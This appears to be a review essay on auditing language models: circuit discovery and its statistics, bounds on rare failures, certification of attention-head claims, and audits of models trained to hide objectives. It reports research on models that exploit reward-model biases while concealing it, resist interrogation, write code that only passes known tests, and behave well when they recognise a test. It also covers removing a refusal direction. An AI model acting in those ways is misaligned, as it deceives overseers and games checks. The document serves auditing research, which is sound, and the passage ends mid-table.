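To find the heads, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the score for "Mary" fell relative to "John". They averaged this effect over many sentences and looked for heads with a large average. Newer software scores every connection by the average described earlier, then keeps the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, usually at least 80%.

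*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this procedure assumes a single mechanism performs the whole task. Suppose connection A has an effect of 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while connection B has an effect of 2 only on the other half. Both effects average 1, so the software would probably put both connections in the circuit, although no prompt uses both. The result would not show that there were two mechanisms.

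### Good on average, wrong on some prompts

To test a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and calculate how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit) ÷ (preference with the full model)

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that the 87% score of Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the circuit's preference and the full model's preference over all the prompts, then divided the first average by the second. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure.

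For example, suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging each one's preferences and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The circuit is wrong by a factor of two on both prompts, but you can't tell that from either 80% or 125%.

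On real prompts, the scores varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the recipient's name came second. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

The most extreme scores are probably less worrying than they look. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that these usually occur on prompts where the full model hardly prefers either answer. The calculation then divides by a number close to zero, so a small discrepancy becomes a very large percentage. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others. The extreme scores also persisted when the researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging wasn't the main cause.

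But this doesn't explain every bad score. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which doesn't divide by the model's preference. It compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full model give to every possible next token, and is zero when they agree exactly. The paper tested three published circuits on a million pairs of prompts each. One prompt in each pair was the test, and the other supplied the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit.

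| What the circuit should predict | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's name | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| A year later than the one given | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| The next parameter in a description of computer code | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

Even on its ten worst pairs, the years circuit's most likely answers were valid. The names circuit, however, could give a high probability to the wrong name on ordinary sentences. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun at a store and Rachel gives someone a basketball. The full model predicted Brandon as the recipient, but the circuit predicted Rachel.

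The name circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't identify them. Their sentences used only eight objects, so there could easily be worse cases they didn't test.

### The order of the names, or the wording

Franco and colleagues looked for the different mechanisms directly, using ACC++, which traces why each head attended where it did on one prompt. They ran it on sentences with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They then measured the share of signals each pair of traces had in common and grouped similar traces together.

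In GPT-2 Small, the traces split cleanly into two clusters according to the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the traces formed a larger number of small clusters, grouped by wording. The researchers also concluded that in Gemma-2 2B, different prompt formats go with distinctly different circuits. So an auditor can't assume that the groups found in one model will be right for another.

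The two GPT-2 clusters share many components, including one of the name movers, but this head receives different signals in each. In one traced prompt, "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' software labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover responds to that signal. When the recipient's name comes first, the same signal would mark the wrong person, and the model instead uses more general cues about repeated structure. The labels are only suggestive, but the signals differ however they are labelled.

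The average effect of each head would show that this name mover matters for both orders, but not that it finds the name in two different ways. Averaging the signals themselves would be worse, because they point in partly opposite directions and would partly cancel, much as q did in the earlier toy example.

Wu and colleagues found similar groups with a different method. They studied how GPT-2 Small chooses a singular or plural verb and found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

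An intervention based on one sentence can backfire on another. Wu and colleagues used a circuit they had found on one sentence to push the model towards a plural verb on another, but the model moved towards a singular verb instead. An auditor who plans to suppress a harmful behaviour by editing a circuit should therefore test the edit on wordings that were not used to find the circuit.

Training might be able to force a model to use one circuit for every wording. Wu and colleagues tested this on sparse models, in which most of the parameters are zero. As the models became sparser, circuits for different wordings of one task overlapped more. However, circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, and on one of the two tasks tested, the increase was comparable. The models may simply have been reusing their few remaining connections for everything.

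### Adding up the words in a sentence

Even on a single prompt, the usual software averages away some detail. A connection operates at every token position, and its effect at "Mary" may be quite different from its effect at the second "John". Most automatic methods add these effects into one score. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this.

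Adding up a connection's effects across positions can hide how the model works, because large effects with opposite signs can cancel. A connection with an effect of 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, so software that ranks connections by the size of their total effect puts it last. Small effects can also add up. A connection with an effect of 1.5 at each of two positions scores 3 and outranks a connection with an effect of 2 at the only position where it matters.

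Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's connections on the name task in several ways. When they prevented effects at different positions from cancelling out, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% when they kept the ranking method the same and used different subsets of the prompts. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any position, instead of by the sum of the sizes of their effects at all positions, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

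They then built circuits that could include a connection at some positions and leave it out at others. On the task of predicting a later year, these circuits matched the model about as well as ordinary circuits did, while using orders of magnitude fewer connections. The new circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on the name task, in both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, and on a gender-bias test in Llama.

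Position-aware averaging is harder when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token of one may play a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide each prompt into parts with the same role, such as the subject of the sentence, and averaged over those parts. This worked about as well as dividing the prompts by hand. But every prompt must have the same parts in the same order, which would be difficult to arrange for ordinary conversations.

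### Would another sample give the same circuit?

A connection's effect varies considerably from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated these effects exactly in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

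Averaging reduces this noise, but choosing a circuit can amplify what remains. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05, which is larger than the 0.02 difference between the true averages. If the circuit has room for only one of the two connections, chance will largely decide which is included.

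Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, with replacement, and found a circuit for each sample. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average overlap, 0.799. The finding that circuits depend on wording can still be true. If half of the sentences in a test set put the recipient first, most large samples from it would contain both orders in similar proportions, so the software could return nearly the same mixed circuit every time. A stable circuit is evidence that the sample was large enough, but it doesn't show that the model has only one mechanism.

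Some of the instability comes from the approximation and can be reduced. The standard method, EAP-IG, changes the input gradually from one prompt to the other, and records at each step how sensitive the output is to a given activation. It multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the sensitivity at each step by the change during that step:

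CEAP score = sum over steps k of (sensitivity at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 while the sensitivity is 2, then by 0.1 while the sensitivity is 10. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average sensitivity, which gives 1 × 6 = 6. CEAP multiplies each change by the sensitivity at that step and adds the results, which gives 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. CEAP is correct in this case because the activation had almost finished changing by the time it had much influence. In tests with four samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

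### Averaging the traces instead

Auditors can still use statistics. The traces of the name task fall into recognisable families, and Wu and colleagues found that circuits for prompts with the same template are usually highly similar. An average within one family can therefore describe that family well.

Keeping a record for each prompt is important until the families are known. If two components each matter on half of the prompts, their averages are the same whether they work together on one half or separately on different halves. Per-prompt traces distinguish these cases because they show which components were active together. Per-prompt scores, which Wu and colleagues used to find their groups, also distinguish them.

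*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a simple statistic of this kind. It finds a circuit for each prompt, then keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits. This identifies a common core, but which components it includes depends on the threshold. If 70% of the prompts put the recipient second, a 50% threshold would keep components used only for that order and discard those used only when the recipient comes first. Grouping the traces before applying the threshold would avoid this.

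Franco and colleagues traced the name task in mGPT, a multilingual model, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same components in every language, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. The traces grouped first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language.

Traces from related languages also tended to be more alike. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their distance in grammar (0.83) and in ancestry (0.88). In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. These figures are tentative because four languages give only six pairs to compare. Still, a list of the important heads would have shown only that the languages share components.

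Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about finding every circuit for a task, because people can phrase a request in endless ways. They are right that 15 templates can't show how many families ordinary use would produce. But an auditor can check whether new prompts fit the known families, and treat any that don't as unexplained.

Some tasks may have no useful families of inputs. Exam questions on different subjects, for instance, have little in common for an average to capture. Wu and Barez therefore looked for a separate circuit for each question in two such benchmarks, MMLU and ARC, and found small circuits that recovered much of the model's performance on single questions.

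### What to report besides the mean

An auditor should report results for each family of prompts, along with its share of the sample. Suppose a circuit reproduces 95% of the behaviour when the recipient comes second and 70% when the recipient comes first. In an evenly split test set, the mean is 82.5%. If 90% of real prompts put the recipient first, the mean for real prompts is 72.5%, which a reader can calculate only from the separate results.

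The report should also describe the worst cases. A high percentile is more useful here than the largest error, because the largest error in a sample doesn't limit how large errors outside it can be. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many prompts are needed to estimate a percentile. With 1,049 independent prompts, for example, there is a 95% chance that the sixth-largest error is at least as large as the true 99th percentile. The auditor should also print the worst prompts in full, since a pattern such as the kisses and necklaces may be obvious to a reader. If the score is a ratio, the report should include the gap before division, so that readers can tell real failures from high scores caused by dividing by a number near zero.

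Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the search on at least 100 resamples to show how stable a circuit is. They tentatively propose an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 100 connections each would need to share about 89 of them to reach 0.8.

The settings used to find a circuit also need to be reported, because different settings can produce different circuits with similar scores. On the task of predicting a later year, Méloux and colleagues found two circuits in a Llama model with error rates of 19% and 20%. They used a different averaging rule and different replacement activations for each, and the two circuits overlapped very little (Jaccard index 0.086).

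The choice of replacement activations also changes the circuit's task. If they come from similar sentences with other names, the model still has the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. If the auditor sets the activations to zero, the circuit must also work out that a name is needed. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's tests, just letting the replacement sentence mention a different place and object raised the name circuit's mean divergence from 0.59 to 5.15.

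## How many inputs does a safety claim need?

If an auditor tests n randomly chosen inputs and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean traces therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%, and even a million clean outputs can't rule out a rate of three in a million, which could still mean thousands of failures a day in a widely used model. Researchers can estimate rarer failures if they accept further assumptions. Claims about how a model works need sampling too, because even an auditor who can read every activation can test only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

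### No failures in a sample

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it receives. If an auditor draws n inputs at random, the chance that the model passes on all of them is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean sample would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

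p ≈ 3/n

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the sample contains one failure, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Medicine uses the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The article notes that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit and the true rate may be zero. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if only 100 of a million test inputs are in Welsh, the bound for Welsh is 3%.

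*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, 100 traces without a harmful mechanism would be compatible with up to 75 million cases a day, and a million monitored outputs without a failure would be compatible with up to 7,500. An auditor would need 7.5 billion clean messages, or three days' traffic, to lower the limit to one a day. The volume has probably grown since, as ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026).

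### When a clean sample proves less

A count of zero covers only the failures that the auditor would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before relying on such a count. If a monitor detects a share D of failures, each input has a chance p × D of being a detected failure. A sample with no detections therefore gives

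p ≈ 3/(n × D)

In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, one deception probe would have caught about 5% of the lies told by models trained to hide something. With that probe, a million inputs without a detected lie would give an upper bound of 60 lies per million inputs, equivalent to 150,000 ChatGPT messages a day. The auditor would also have to check thousands of false alarms before reporting no detected lies.

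Choosing inputs by hand is a more serious problem. Suppose 1% of real requests contain scrambled text and the model fails on all of them, but the auditor's test set has none. After a million clean results, the 3/n rule would give a bound of three in a million, when the true failure rate is 1%. The rule is especially unsuitable for published traces, because researchers select them for being readable. Deliberately difficult prompts have the opposite bias. A model that passes them all is probably safer in ordinary use than 3/n suggests, but the auditor can't calculate how much safer without knowing how often such prompts occur.

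Even a random sample goes out of date. If a share s of real inputs is unlike anything in the test, the model could fail on all of them, so

failure rate in use ≤ 3/n + s

If s is 1%, the bound stays above 1% no matter how large the test is. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, so a random sample of last year's messages may not represent this year's well.

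Rewording a question can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in eight million per attempt. For the riskiest rewording, it was 28%. An auditor who tests one wording therefore learns little about the others. Testing 1,000 rewordings of one question is also not equivalent to testing 1,000 independent inputs, because the rewordings cover only one subject.

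How often a model gives harmful answers also depends on its settings for generating text. When the same model always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. The 3/n rule can account for this randomness if the auditor samples one answer to each random input, using the deployed model's settings. The rule doesn't apply if the auditor's test always picks the most likely next token but the deployed model samples.

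### Estimating failures the sample doesn't contain

A prompt that didn't produce a harmful output may still have come close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these near misses to forecast what would happen with many more prompts. For each test prompt, they measured the chance p of a particular harmful output and converted it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

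They then fitted a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts each have at least a 10^−6 chance of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10^−4 chance. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast is then about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. An auditor who tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no harmful output, even though the riskiest 1 in 100,000 are forecast to produce one in about every 60 attempts.

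Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts designed to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

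This method is useful for deciding where to look harder, but it isn't a guarantee. Most of the tests measured the chance of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the chance of any harmful answer. A line fitted to ten points can also change a lot with a different sample of prompts. And the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it doesn't solve the problem of hand-picked inputs.

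Angell and colleagues estimated the small chances themselves more efficiently. They steered a model with a difference-of-means vector to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that, and gave each answer a weight:

weight = (chance that the original writes this answer) ÷ (chance that the unsafe version writes it)

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original gives a harmful answer. Suppose the original does so 0.01% of the time and the unsafe version 20% of the time. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 would be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, which is correct. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones.

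In their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If it almost never writes one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. The researchers also relied on other language models to judge the answers, and tested only single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering.

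Liu and colleagues found a way to use activations without a second model. Their software generates many answers at once, pausing at intervals to group the partial answers by their activations. It copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded groups, then adjusts the weights so that each group keeps the same total weight. If a group has 1 of 100 partial answers, the software might replace it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0002. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers, and it is correct on average however the software forms the groups.

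A method that is correct on average can still be unreliable in a single run. One story prompt led to toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. With one of the best groupings, the average estimate over 40 runs was 1.25 per 100,000, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.07, larger than the rate itself. The close match was partly luck, because the reference figure came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million. Overall, this grouping was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping the answers only by how toxic they already looked was less efficient than ordinary sampling, so the activations gave useful early information about whether the text would become toxic.

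Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, generated artificial activations instead of text. They estimated probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 that a chosen token would rank first in transformers with one to four layers. This is still far from estimating the probability of a safety failure in a large model. Older methods that searched for text that would make the token rank first often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another older method, which recombined parts of real activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed failure.

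### The minimum cost of a claim about mechanism

These methods estimate how often a model produces some output. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many experiments an auditor needs to establish how the model produces that output.

Take the claim "these two attention heads carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts". Many possible mechanisms would make it false. The hardest one to rule out is the one whose experimental results would look most like the real network's. The information distance, D*, measures how different those results are per experiment:

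D* = max over w of { min over θ′ of [ sum over a of w(a) × KL(P(a, θ), P(a, θ′)) ] }

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ is a mechanism that makes the claim false, a is a type of experiment, and w(a) is the share of the auditor's experiments of type a. P gives the probabilities of the possible results, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. The maximum means the auditor chooses the most informative mix of experiments.

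If the auditor accepts at most a chance α of asserting a false claim, the average number of experiments they need to be sure of asserting a true one is at least

log(1/α) ÷ D*

The 3/n rule is a special case. Suppose a model never fails and the auditor wants to show that its failure rate is below c. The nearest false mechanism fails at a rate of exactly c, and its distance is −ln(1 − c), or about c. With α at 5%, the auditor needs at least ln 20 ÷ c inputs, or about 3/c.

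For the two attention heads, suppose the true success rate is 95% and the nearest false mechanism succeeds on 90% of prompts. Then

D* = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0167

and the minimum is about 180 experiments. If the true success rate is 91%, D* falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. The gap to the threshold is five times smaller and the cost is 29 times higher, close to the inverse-square rule that He and colleagues derive.

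They describe a procedure that approaches this minimum as α becomes very small. After each experiment, software compares how well the results fit an average over all mechanisms with how well they fit the best false one. When the first fit is 1/α times as good as the second, or 20 times for a 5% risk, the auditor asserts the claim. They call this a certificate. The auditor can check the ratio as often as they like without raising the risk of error above α.

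### When behaviour carries no evidence

If D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. He and colleagues showed this with two small networks of noisy units. One has feedback between its units and the other passes signals along a chain, but their outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. The claim being tested was that a network has more than zero integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness of how far a system works as a whole. The claim is true of the first network, which has 0.28 bits, and false of the second, which has zero. An auditor who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can't tell the two networks apart, so can't establish the claim.

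Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches those odds after about four. So a few internal measurements can identify the right network when unlimited behavioural testing can't. But partial access may leave other questions open. When one unit of a four-unit network was not recorded, networks with 0 to 1.13 bits of integrated information could produce identical recordings.

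The same is true of the earlier toy example, where, for the claim that r is an unused copy of q, D* is zero until the auditor changes q or r without changing the other.

### Certifying circuits

He and colleagues then tested claims about which attention heads carry an answer. At the last token, they replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those heads' outputs from a second prompt, and counted a success if the model switched to the second prompt's answer. A set passes a threshold of 0.9 if the model switches on more than 90% of prompts.

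Researchers usually estimate such a success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. In GPT-2 models, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this test 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Chance alone can produce errors this often, because a set of heads with a true success rate of 89.5% has about a 39% chance of succeeding on more than 90 out of 100 prompts. In 3,600 audits of such false claims using the certificates, none passed.

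To test the method on models where nobody knows the answer in advance, the researchers audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were naming a recipient, recalling a capital city and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they registered the claim, the candidate sets of heads and a predicted range for the number of interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims, so an auditor could use a small pilot to estimate how many interventions a certificate will need. However, finding the candidates and running the pilots took 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the certificates.

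They also certified a claim about refusal in five models. The claim is that, for more than 90% of harmful requests, removing some direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing. Certifying it took 120 to 200 interventions per model. On a set of 572 harmful requests, the models refused 65% to 91% before the direction was removed and at most 1.4% afterward.

All these certificates are about success rates over a stated set of prompts. In the GPT-2 tests, for example, the prompts came from 12 sentence templates and 149 names. A certificate for those prompts doesn't cover a new wording, which may use a different circuit. A certificate with a threshold of 0.9 also allows the heads to fail on nearly 10% of the prompts it covers. The certified "universal" claims, such as "no pair of heads is enough", cover every pair of heads, not every input. Ruling out all pairs in a model took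 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, compared with about 1,000 for all single heads.

### Different circuits from the same training recipe

A certificate may not hold for a retrained model. He and colleagues studied ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seeds. All ten models named the recipient correctly on 91% to 99% of prompts. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest set of attention heads sufficient for the answer had exactly one head in two models, two heads in four models and three heads in three models. In the tenth model, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one model and 23.6% in another.

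The circuit can also change during a single training run. In the run studied most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. An auditor should state which version of the model each claim about a circuit applies to, and repeat the test after further training.

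Some claims need far more inputs than others, which makes it hard to budget for a whole set. Across the ten runs and four tasks, He et al. calculated the minimum number of inputs needed for each of 1,199 true claims, and the 1% that needed the most accounted for 54% of the total. They also proved that the share of claims left unresolved falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of inputs allowed per claim, so halving that share takes at least four times as many inputs.

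### Can more data make up for less access?

Developers often restrict what outside auditors can see, so it would help to know whether extra inputs can compensate. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this on three tasks by comparing probes trained with different levels of access to a model, numbers of queries and numbers of parameters.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped most, and access to internal layers added little, since the gap is a property of the outputs. The second task was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Its AUROC improved by 0.08 on average when it was also given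 the raw score behind the prediction, and by a further 0.06 with the last hidden layer.

The third task was detecting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes that used only text and token probabilities reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Adding activations from one hidden layer raised this to 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. For this task, an auditor without internal access could partly make up for that by using 30 times as much data.

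Training on more transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie, perhaps because they learned details specific to the kind in the training data. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore gain more from new kinds of example than from more of the same. The exact trade-offs probably don't apply to other audits, since the first two tasks used small artificial classifiers and the third used one benchmark.

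### What would a random sample of traces cost?

An auditor could avoid hand-picked traces by drawing prompts at random from real use. Each graph takes one to two hours, so labour would be the main constraint. The auditor would need to trace about four prompts for each usable result, at the success rate Lindsey and colleagues estimated. The table assumes that unsuccessful traces take as long as successful ones and that no usable trace shows the harmful mechanism.

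| Usable traces | 95% upper bound on the mechanism's rate | Prompts to trace | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 100 | 100–200 |
| 100 | 3% | 400 | 400–800 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,200 | 1,200–2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12,000 | 12,000–24,000 |

The work in the last row would take one person 6 to 12 years full-time, before any validation. By comparison, Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation of a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had three researchers for six days. If they had spent eight hours a day only tracing random prompts, they would have produced about 18 to 36 usable traces, enough for a bound of 8% to 15%.

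Even these bounds assume that the mechanism is no more common on prompts with unreadable traces than on other prompts, which is doubtful for attacks written in unusual text. Automated labelling would be much cheaper. Patel and colleagues paid 5 to 60 cents per graph, and at that rate 12,000 graphs would cost $600 to $7,200. But if the software missed half of the cases, the bound would double.

Random traces are more practical for common mechanisms. If 20 of 100 usable traces show a mechanism, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 13% to 29%, which is precise enough for many purposes. But if the mechanism occurs on one prompt in 10,000, there is only about a 1% chance that 100 traces will include it.

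For rare failures, the auditor could instead run a quick test on a large random sample and trace a random selection of the failures it finds. By the 3/n rule, if all of 30 usable traces show the same mechanism, the auditor can be 95% confident that it is present in at least 90% of the failures of that kind. If one trace in four is usable, this would take 120 to 240 hours. The result would cover only failures that the test can detect and researchers can trace, but the large sample would also let the auditor estimate how often those failures occur.

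## What have audits of language models done with both kinds of evidence?

Auditors have mostly used internal evidence to find leads, which they then test by changing a prompt or an activation. This can work well on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. In a 2025 blind audit, three of four teams found the objective Anthropic had hidden in a model. But in a later benchmark of 56 such models, an AI investigator did best with tools that only send prompts and read the replies. Internal evidence has also shown that a released model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, but this finding falls far short of showing that a model is safe.

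### A model trained to please its grader

The reward models that score a chat model's answers during training make mistakes, and the chat model can learn to exploit these instead of being helpful. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do this. It first trained the model on made-up documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

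Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The result shows that access matters, but not how much of the benefit came from the activations and how much from the data.

Auditors used internal and external evidence together. According to an article from the United Nations University, they found unusual activations when the model exploited a bias, and linked its odd outputs to the training documents about biases. Text the model wrote outside the assistant role also contained clues. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the original figures. When researchers had the model write the user's next message, 1.2%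 of samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when it continued a text describing the assistant in the third person. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one clue.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same objective. They found features for reward-model biases that were active at the start of the assistant's turn in every conversation they looked at, even when none of the biases applied. In one graph, these features led to others that made the model end a poem with a verse about the poem itself, which is one of the planted biases. Suppressing features along the path removed the verse.

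The blind audit showed that people could discover the objective without being told what to look for. The graphs showed how the objective produced particular answers, which the audit had not done. But the researchers who made the graphs already knew the objective, so their success doesn't show whether an auditor could have discovered it by tracing. A few graphs also can't show how often the model exploits a bias in ordinary use.

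To let other researchers test their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a similar way. The model learned to exploit even biases they had left out of the second stage of training. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never admitted this behavior, even to an automated interrogator that had been told about it.

The two sampling methods also produced almost nothing in 100 attempts each. For the user's next message, this is compatible with the original result, because at the original rate of 1.2% there is a 30% chance that 100 samples contain no clue. For the third-person text, the original rate was 11.4%, which makes that chance less than one in 100,000, so the new model does seem harder to catch with this method.

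The researchers then tried a population statistic, using a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the ordinary version of Llama. For each feature, they added up its activation at the start of the assistant's turn over all the prompts in their training data, then examined the 20 features with the largest totals. One of these was active when the model wrote needless decimal places, put a country's population in brackets, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the made-up documents. A single feature that connects such different habits is a strong hint that they have a common cause.

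It is only a hint, however. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who counted how often it was active would also count many chemistry answers that don't exploit any bias. To find out whether the model uses the feature to exploit biases, the auditor would need to suppress the feature and see whether the habits disappear. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether finding this feature would have helped a team that had no idea what to look for.

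### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench compares tools on many models. Its creators planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that only passes the known tests. They made four models for each behaviour, two trained on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it. One model in each pair then learned to imitate evasive answers when questioned, while the other was trained with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions directly.

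The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. In each test, it could chat with the target and use at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
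| None | 35.5% |
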